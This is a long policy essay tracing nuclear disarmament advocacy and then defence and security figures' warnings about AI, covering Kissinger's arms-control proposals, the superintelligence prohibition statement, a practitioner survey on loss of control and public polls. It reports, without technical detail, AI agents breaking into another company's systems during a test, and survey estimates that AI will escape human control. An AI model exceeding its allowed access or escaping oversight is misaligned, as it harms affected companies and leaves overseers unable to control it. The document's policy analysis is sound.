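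In Berlin in June 2013 Obama proposed that the United States and Russia cut their deployed long-range warheads by up to another third. Moscow was not interested, partly because of American missile defences, the issue over which the Reykjavik summit had failed. Russia seized Crimea the following spring. The INF Treaty, Reagan's main disarmament achievement, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

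### The ban treaty and the end of New START

Governments without nuclear weapons wrote a treaty banning them, which the four had not asked for. On 7 July 2017, at a UN conference that no nuclear state attended, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons, or to let anyone station them on their territory. Only the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or is under American nuclear protection.

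The campaign for the ban relied on different people and a different argument. Diplomats from Austria, Mexico, Norway and other countries worked with the Red Cross and activist groups, and they talked about what a nuclear explosion does to people rather than whether deterrence was still good for American security. They hoped to make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties had done with landmines. The insiders' appeal had reached a president and helped to produce limits that lasted fifteen years, but it didn't bind anyone to abolition. The ban does bind the countries that joined it, though none of them had nuclear weapons.

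New START lasted longer than the good relations that produced it. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years in February 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American or Russian long-range weapons. When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met that spring, they could not agree even to call for talks on a successor.

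The world had about 26,000 nuclear warheads when the four published their first article, and less than half that number in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Much of the fall came from dismantling weapons that the United States and Russia had already retired, and fewer of those are left. China is expanding its arsenal. The institute estimated that it had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, and Ford thinks it wants at least parity with the United States and Russia. The four warned in 2011 that American and Russian cuts would reach a limit if other countries expanded their arsenals.

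The modernisation programme that helped get the treaty ratified has outlasted it. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $185 billion promised in 2010, because it includes the cost of operating the existing forces and an allowance for overruns. By 2024 the estimated cost of the new land-based missile had risen 81 percent to about $141 billion. The increase triggered a compulsory review under a 1982 law against cost overruns that carries Sam Nunn's name, but the Pentagon decided to go ahead with the missile.

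### Would it have happened without the articles?

Obama supported nuclear disarmament before the four called for abolition. As a student in 1983, he wrote sympathetically about campus anti-nuclear groups for a Columbia University magazine. In 2005, as a senator, he visited weapons sites in the former Soviet Union with Richard Lugar, who had worked with Nunn on the 1991 law on securing Soviet weapons. In October 2007, as a candidate, he promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and he repeated that promise in his Prague speech.

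But he made the promise nine months after the first article, and it is much easier to believe that the four made it safer to say. A young Democrat with little experience of defence was proposing something that his opponents would normally have called naive. McCain endorsed the same goal in the campaign, and Sagan traces the revival of interest in disarmament to the article. Without the article, Obama would probably still have favoured abolition and mentioned it in a paragraph about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he might well not have made it the subject of his first big speech on nuclear weapons. The four deserve more credit for this change in what a president said than for any other policy change.

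Resolution 1887 depended on that speech, so the four deserve some credit for it too, though the resolution changed little. They had less to do with the posture review, which Congress had ordered in 2007 and any new president would have had to produce. The promise not to use nuclear weapons against compliant non-nuclear states was Obama's decision, and the four hadn't asked for it.

New START would very likely have happened without the articles. The 1991 treaty was going to expire whoever was president, and the American military valued its inspections. In 2008 the four called for extending those inspections, but so did many officials with no interest in abolition. Scowcroft, who argued in 2012 against cutting to very low numbers of weapons, campaigned hard for New START.

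The articles may still have influenced the vote through Kissinger. In 1987 he publicly criticised the terms of the INF Treaty, which was a better deal for the United States than New START. In 2010 he stood beside a Democratic president and asked Republicans to vote for New START. By then he had signed three articles calling for cuts, and opposing a small one would have been awkward. If he had come out against the treaty, Republicans looking for a reason to vote no would have had an excellent one, and seven switched votes would have defeated it. There is no way to test this, and he might have supported the treaty anyway, as Baker and Powell did.

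Nunn's work outside the articles mattered more than the articles did for policy on nuclear material and fuel. American programmes to secure bomb material went back to the 1991 law, and the Bush administration had started an international effort against nuclear terrorism in 2006, which Obama promised in Prague to strengthen. Obama's nuclear security summits were new, and a different president might not have held them. The fuel reserve grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's offer of money, which came before the first article. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the reserve in December 2010 and received the fuel in 2019. Nunn helped to bring the reserve about by raising money and negotiating for years. The appeal probably made it a little easier for governments to contribute.

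The four may also have contributed indirectly to the ban treaty. The Prague speech raised hopes, and a year later the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on a sentence about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war that campaigners used as their starting point. When the promised cuts stalled, many non-nuclear governments gave up waiting for the nuclear states to disarm. But non-nuclear governments had been impatient since the 1960s, and any estimate of how much the disappointment after Prague added is guesswork.

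Ford, who thinks that relations between governments determine how many weapons they keep, would give the four even less credit. The American stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads at the end of the Cold War to some 5,100 in September 2009 and 3,750 in 2020. More than nine-tenths of the reduction therefore came before Obama's policies could have had any effect, under presidents who had not made abolition their goal. Ford concludes that easing tension made the cuts possible, rather than the other way round. The timing supports him on warhead numbers, but it is weaker evidence about test bans or the safety of uranium, where a determined official can achieve something even when relations are poor.

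RSIS, a Singapore institute, published *Re-thinking the Political Strategy for Nuclear Disarmament* on 27 March 2014, nine days after Russia annexed Crimea. The brief concluded that the momentum the four and Obama had created "has essentially been lost". It attributed this to the strategy, not just to the recent crisis with Russia. Washington and Moscow were to keep negotiating arms control in the hope that this would somehow lead to abolition by every nuclear state, but nobody had established whether the others wanted to take part. The brief recommended formally asking each of them, even at the risk of a decisive no.

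## Which defence and security figures have warned about AI, and what do they say?

Henry Kissinger, who had doubted nuclear abolition even while signing articles that called for it, spent much of his last five years warning about AI. He began in June 2018 with "How the Enlightenment Ends", an essay in The Atlantic. It argued that engineers were producing a technology that might come to dominate human life without any philosophy to guide it, and it suggested a presidential commission on the subject. His last book on AI, *Genesis*, was published a year after his death in November 2023. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

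From 2018 Shultz led a Hoover Institution project on how governments should respond to new technologies, including AI. In 2021 Nunn's charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, published a study of the benefits and risks of using AI in nuclear-weapon systems.

### Kissinger on AI arms control

Kissinger thought secrecy would make AI weapons harder to control than nuclear ones. He told an audience at MIT in February 2019 that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). The superpowers could let each other count their missiles without losing much, because a missile in a protected silo still deters an enemy who knows it is there. But a government that shows a rival how its AI breaks into computer networks helps the rival copy the method or block it.

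In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger and two co-authors wrote at length about a struggle between the United States and China for supremacy in the technology. Gizmodo's review, *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War*, put this down to old habits. But Kissinger did not want an open-ended contest. In November 2022, aged 99, he told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that if the leading powers found no way to limit AI, it would be "simply a mad race for some catastrophe", Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

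He set out his remedy the following October with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had served in Clinton's Pentagon. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote that two years of discussions with technology leaders had convinced them that governments must act at once, before anyone could be sure how dangerous AI would be. They wanted to adapt the methods of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, worked together to stop other countries getting the bomb and agreed to limit missile defences. They did not mention the appeal for nuclear abolition that Kissinger had signed.

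Kissinger and Allison also rejected the most drastic proposals for AI. Elon Musk had asked for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. Kissinger and Allison thought all three repeated nuclear proposals, such as Baruch's, that had failed because they asked leading states to give up some sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

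That claim is a little too strong. In 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, Nixon gave up America's biological weapons even though the Soviet Union had its own programme, which it later expanded in secret. But Nixon still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and few people expected biological weapons to decide the Cold War. Many officials do expect AI to decide the contest with China, so the exception is only modestly encouraging for someone who wants a ban.

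Kissinger and Allison saw three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, all of which make AI harder to control. Governments led the development of the bomb, but private companies lead in AI and are likely to give national interests too little weight as they compete. Inspectors can count warheads and missiles, but they can't easily observe what a laboratory is doing with software. Nuclear arms control took decades to develop, but some experts told Kissinger and Allison that machines would begin to set their own objectives within about five years.

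They proposed starting with a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies to draft mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company released a new model. Meanwhile Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would meet privately, perhaps after a summit in San Francisco that November, to discuss how they judged the risks and what they were doing about them. An advisory group of scientists from both countries would prepare the next round of talks. In the longer run, governments would negotiate the creation of an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

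It isn't obvious what such an agency's inspectors would inspect, since Kissinger and Allison had just explained that AI is hard to observe. They hinted at an answer by asking the commission to keep assessing how much computing power it takes to train the largest models. Training needs many specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors could count. Kissinger and Allison did not develop the idea, and it would become less useful if companies learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

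### Mullen, Rice and the call for a prohibition

Two years later, other former officials signed the kind of request that Kissinger and Allison had dismissed. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*). The signatories said the prohibition should stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

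Admiral Mike Mullen has the strongest military credentials of the statement's signatories. He was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and in 2010 his letter of support helped New START through the Senate. Susan Rice, who also signed, was Obama's ambassador to the United Nations when the Security Council voted for Resolution 1887, and later his national security adviser. Both had left government by the time they signed. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, named both and their former posts in its report on the statement.

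*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, also quotes two less famous security officials. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy in Obama's National Security Council, said that nobody should unleash a technology that is as lethal as humanity, and smarter and faster, until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, said that if researchers were warning of extinction, people would be imprudent not to listen. The release has no comment from Mullen or Rice, so it shows that they accepted the statement but not which of its reasons persuaded them.

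Campaigners and insiders had made separate appeals about nuclear weapons, but both signed the superintelligence statement. Its signatories include Mullen and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty.

The prohibition is conditional, and it would leave companies free to build AI for medicine or energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures first. But the signatories did not specify who would impose the prohibition, what counts as developing superintelligence, or how anyone would establish a consensus or measure buy-in. They also listed no first steps like the eight proposed in 2007. A short text is easier for an admiral and an actor to sign together, but it doesn't show how much each would accept in practice, and someone who thinks superintelligence is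 fifty years away gives up very little by signing.

### The practitioners' survey

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit research group, is better evidence of what people in the profession think than a few signatures. IST collected 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 September, reports the results.

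IST recruited people through its professional networks rather than at random. It sent 350 invitations, asked people to suggest others, and received fewer than a third as many completed surveys as it had sent invitations. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 to those who finished it. Sixteen people answered in an interview, which might have made them more careful to sound responsible. The method probably favours people who already think AI is an important policy issue, as IST's team acknowledges, since officials who consider AI mostly hype have little reason to complete such a long survey.

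The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project. The project began in the same month as the superintelligence statement. Hamza Chaudhry, FLI's lead on AI and national security, advised on the survey and spoke at the launch. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting expert forecasts. Still, FLI campaigns for a prohibition, so its backing is a reason to check the headline numbers against the detailed ones.

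Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the American government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter had served for 20 years or more. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the White House or its agencies, and 21 percent in intelligence. They included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals and major generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that many were still in government. But IST kept the answers confidential and counted current and former officials together.

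Fifty-five percent of the respondents gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 35 percent gave defence, command and weapons. About 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They know more about AI than the average general and may hold different views.

### How likely did they think loss of control was?

The median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for systems that significantly surpass people in every domain was 2038, although twenty respondents said that would never happen.

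IST then asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of those who answered put it at 10 percent or higher. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends. People may have split so widely because they understood the question differently. Someone who counted a single program escaping a test environment would give a high number, while someone who pictured humanity unable to stop a hostile system would give a lower one.

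Their estimates for catastrophe were much lower. Most put the probability of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 below 10 percent, while 26 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Most of these practitioners therefore thought that AI might well escape control in some sense but did not expect it to kill millions of people.

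Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote the survey's foreword with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner. The survey's most quoted result compares the risk people expected with the risk they would accept. The idea for this comparison came from Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime bomb programme, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

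Shanahan and Reiner wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That majority was 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 people in the sample. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, and 16 percent chose the same range for both questions, so we can't tell whether they thought the risk was above or below their limit. The remaining 45 percent, about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept. It is remarkable that so many experienced officials would say this, but they were fewer than a quarter of the sample.

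Another 24 percent of those asked were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk. The rest disagreed widely. 35 percent of all answers were below a 1 percent risk, and 12 percent were at 20 percent or more.

At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A median of 33 percent doesn't support that. The survey does show that few respondents dismissed the possibility, a weaker finding but still an important one for anyone who thinks security professionals regard loss of control as science fiction.

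All these answers came before the public learned about the summer's AI incidents. The survey opened shortly after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It closed just before reports that AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Similar disclosures about other companies' models followed in late July and August. Respondents might give higher estimates of loss of control today, but nobody has asked them the same questions again.

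IST had already asked a smaller group, respondents with cybersecurity expertise, about a situation very close to what happened. It asked how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. Only 42 people answered. None was highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

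### What the practitioners wanted done

They agreed most about nuclear weapons. Asked which red lines they would propose, 96 percent said that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent that AI should not autonomously control the systems that command them. Support fell as the subject moved away from the bomb:

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| People make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
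| No autonomous control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No AI starting military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Many of the nuclear specialists shared Perry's fear. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's optional section on nuclear weapons, 62 percent put faulty or ambiguous advice from AI among their top three risks. The same share chose the danger that officers short of time would trust AI too readily, unlike Perry's general, who doubted the computer's warning in 1979. One respondent described an AI-enabled false warning that speeds up decisions during a crisis and contributes to an inadvertent nuclear exchange.

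On AI more broadly, the sample was cautious but divided. Asked about the balance between speed and safety in developing AI, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety, including 12 percent who strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent favoured speed, including 2 percent who strongly prioritised it. IST's published findings include no question on prohibiting superintelligence. The closest one asked which kind of AI system developers should prioritise, and only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. That result doesn't show how many respondents would want governments to prohibit such systems.

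Sixty-one percent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. But when IST asked which measures would be effective against catastrophic risk, international coordination came last, at 44 percent. Respondents may want agreements but doubt that other countries would keep them, and some wrote that such agreements might be hard to design or enforce. Testing and evaluation came first, at either 79 or 74 percent; Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give both figures.

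Respondents also thought that the government could not do this testing alone. They complained that officials lacked the expertise to check AI companies' claims, which would let the companies shape policy in their own interests. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, led its report on the survey with this complaint and with slow responses to AI threats rather than with loss of control. That emphasis fairly reflects the respondents' priorities. When they ranked the top threats from AI to American security, 72 percent named misuse by adversaries, and 39 percent named people gradually ceding agency to machines.

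### Four different requests

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest of these requests for someone in office to make. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, proposed twelve norms for military AI at a meeting in The Hague, including that humans should always control any nuclear launch. WWSG's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, a reprint of a Financial Times column, called the norms a great start, but a limited one because they were not legally binding. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a senator who had worked for the CIA and the Pentagon, introduced a bill to limit the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons.

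Other former officers want the United States to win a race in AI. Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, argued in April 2026 that AI had become a decisive element of military power and that speed matters. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) also said that America could not fight that race with technology it doesn't control. He was warning about dependence on technology that someone else controls, not about people losing control of an AI system, though a headline about a general's AI warning could refer to either.

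Shanahan and Reiner put more weight on safety in competition. They advised the companies and the government to build the capacity to test AI systems thoroughly, which they thought would be a more lasting advantage than matching each move a rival makes. They wrote that companies that released systems faster without such tests would find out only after release whether the people who feared loss of control were right.

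In early 2026, contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Congress created the power to apply that label to keep hostile foreign suppliers out of military systems. On 5 March, a group of security, business and technology leaders wrote to the heads of the two congressional armed services committees that using it against an American company set a dangerous precedent (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). According to Gizmodo, the signatories included Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA; Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who now runs an AI policy group; and a retired Navy vice admiral. They were objecting to the government's use of a legal power, and someone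 could agree with them without worrying about superintelligence.

Less prominent veterans have also written about AI. Santomauro (2026), who served in the submarine force, wrote *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses* for a small Nevada opinion site. He wanted meaningful human control over force, independent audits, and international norms for verifying what governments do with AI. His best argument drew on the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, which sank in 1963 with all 129 men aboard. The Navy set up a strict safety programme within months and has never lost a submarine certified under it. He saw military discipline as a reason to want safeguards. But few officials will have read the piece, and without a senior record he can't give it the weight that Mullen's name gave the FLI statement.

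| Main request | Who made it | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch and other uses of force | Bonnie Jenkins | Serving under secretary of state |
| | Elissa Slotkin | Serving senator, formerly at the CIA and the Pentagon |
| | Rich Santomauro | Former submariner |
| Winning a race, safely or with technology America controls | Robert Dees | Retired major general |
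| | Jack Shanahan | Retired lieutenant general |
| Negotiated and verified limits | Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison | Former officials |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Mike Mullen | Retired admiral |
| | Susan Rice, Jon Wolfsthal and Mark Beall | Former officials |

Some of these figures would fit in more than one row. Santomauro also asked for verification, and a signatory of the FLI statement could easily support human control of nuclear launch. The reverse is less likely, since Jenkins's norms or Dees's race would allow a company to build superintelligence as soon as it knew how.

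All four people in the table who asked for a halt had left government. A serving officer who joined them would contradict the Pentagon, whose January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals don't quite match what people intended). IST's confidential survey is one of the few ways to learn what people still in office think about loss of control, but it combines their answers with those of retired colleagues, so it can't show whether the two groups disagree.

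## How have people and governments responded to warnings about AI from defence figures?

Defence figures' warnings about AI have so far drawn little response of their own. AI risk became a national argument in the United States in September 2026, but an engineer who had just quit Anthropic and the heads of AI companies started it. Mullen and Rice had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence eleven months earlier.

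### Who made the headlines in October 2025

Few people would have learned from headlines about that statement that an admiral had signed it. The headline of Nolan's report named Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon and the "AI godfathers". The Future of Life Institute's own press release did little to correct this emphasis, since it highlighted scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists. CyberScoop did name Mullen and Rice, but it is a publication for computer security specialists.

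Three texts are too few to show how the press as a whole treated the statement, but they suggest a practical problem with long lists of signatories. Reports of the 2007 appeal for nuclear abolition had to name the four, because they were its only authors. A journalist with a prince and an admiral on the same list will usually lead with the prince, and readers who don't know that the admiral signed can't take his support into account.

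### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the same warning about AI is more persuasive from a retired officer or security official than from a scientist, executive or politician. The closest studies either vary the messenger on another subject or examine AI warnings without varying the messenger.

One online experiment varied who made claims about AI's effect on the environment. Negative claims increased support for regulation and positive claims reduced it, but it made hardly any difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist. That is mildly discouraging for anyone who expects credentials to persuade people, though neither speaker was an unexpected messenger.

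The closest study of extinction warnings is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports how 89 people answered the same questionnaire before and after an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. The event centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93 percent, which left little room for change, and rose to 96 percent.

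Newcomers to the subject accounted for the change in estimates. Of the attendees with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20 percent lowered theirs. The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and everyone heard the same speakers, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from that of the speakers. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, warnings will have the least effect on officials and experts who already know the subject, the audience the four mainly wanted to reach.

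*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is more pessimistic about the effect of warnings on the general public. It says the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives on extinction risk captured more attention than any other such effort, but finds little strong evidence that warnings by authority figures have increased public interest. It argues that campaigners should talk about concrete harms instead.

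The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers would show people the same paragraph about losing control of AI, attribute it at random to a retired admiral, a computer scientist, the head of an AI company, a senator or nobody, and then ask whether the government should prohibit superintelligence.

A study comparing how different messengers' warnings about AI affect opinion would need a large sample. Golby, Feaver and Dropp found that military endorsements moved opinion on the use of force by 3 to 7 percentage points. If an admiral had a 7-point advantage over a scientist and opinion was split about evenly, researchers would need about 800 people per messenger for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For a 3-point advantage, they would need about 4,400. An ordinary poll of 2,000 people, split five ways, would reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so a small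 study that found no effect would be weak evidence that the messenger makes no difference.

### How worried Americans already were

In a July 2026 YouGov poll, before September's warnings, 63 percent of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly. The figure was 64 percent in a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two questions were not identical, but a large change in opinion would probably still have shown up.

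Polls that repeat a question give the same impression. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned in June 2025 and 52 percent a year later, a difference small enough to be chance. At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, although a great deal had happened in between, including the attack on Hugging Face.

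Pollsters asked about extinction in several ways that month. Politico's figures come from *Poll* (2026), a report by the conservative outlet Blaze Media on a survey by the London firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the results of a YouGov survey without giving percentages. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

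| Poll | What people were asked, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults (Blaze Media) | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
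| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The share who count as worried therefore ranges from 17 to 73 percent, depending on the question. People can easily be "somewhat concerned" that something could "potentially" happen. The stricter questions gave similar results, with 37 percent of Politico's respondents calling the risk significant or almost certain and 33 percent of the October sample calling it high. About a third of Americans seem to take the risk of extinction seriously, and a larger group is uneasy.

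They also worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs being lost. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

People's answers about what to do depended on the options they were given. Politico's respondents favoured a pause by 48 percent to 31. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. People who tell pollsters they favour a pause may mostly want development to go slower, so defence figures who want a prohibition shouldn't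 count on their support yet.

### Whom they trust

Americans have little confidence in the people now in charge of AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the subject.

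They don't agree on who should be in charge instead. In an earlier Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. None of these questions offered retired officers or security officials as a choice, so the polls don't show whether the public would trust them more on AI than it trusts the industry.

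Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the lack of partisan division on AI striking and sees it as an opportunity. He says the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do".

### What a new messenger could add

The earlier worked example showed that a credible hawk can barely move a listener who already agrees with him. Eight in ten Americans have told the Associated Press that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so a retired general who says the same thing will mostly be agreeing with his audience.

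He might have more influence on public opinion about whether the United States can safely slow down. CBS found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, and that most also want to slow development. People who hold both views need somebody to tell them whether the two are compatible. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs has more authority on that question than a computer scientist. The hawk's advantage should be greatest here, because the usual objection to calls to slow down is that the speaker doesn't understand the enemy.

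Republicans are the other audience he might reach. The parties were close on extinction in the Politico poll, where 17 percent on each side thought it almost certain, but 58 percent on the left wanted a pause, against 44 percent on the right. The gap may be growing. In YouGov's July poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the later Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so. The comparison is rough because different firms ran the polls, but between the two Trump had begun calling warnings about AI a hoax.

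In Guisinger and Saunders's experiments, experts lost their influence on the issues that most divided the political parties. If AI becomes one of those issues, retired officers will persuade fewer people the longer they wait to speak out. But as long as the parties are not sharply divided over AI, a general may have little advantage over any other expert.

### How the Pentagon and the White House answered

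In early September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon left two months before his company shares would have vested, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

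Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon's warning at a defence industry conference on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and described the warning as old fears that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with the government could deal with the harms. *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, notes that Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's failed contract talks with Anthropic and was still defending its supply chain label in court. That dispute is a reason to discount his reply a little.

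Six days later he was slightly more accommodating. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he again criticised claims about extinction and opposed regulating AI products before release, but suggested companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks. He found the Hugging Face attack concerning and said he didn't know what regulation would have stopped it.

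Other defence officials responded by pointing to the race against China. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said the United States must not lose that race and that winning it was probably among the country's most important tasks, militarily and economically, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, citing Politico. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's. He said the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one.

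Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital chief, borrowed a phrase from the nuclear debate when he said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Critics of the four had also objected to unilateral disarmament, though nobody had proposed it. Stanley's objection had more basis, because Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development in the United States until safeguards were in place. But Sanders had also asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause.

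Trump had set the government's position on 10 September. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that he worried about losing to China. *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) reported that he later used social media to suggest an "AI Force" that would help the industry as it grew and also look for "BAD". At the end of September he had technology leaders sign a document promising to police themselves.

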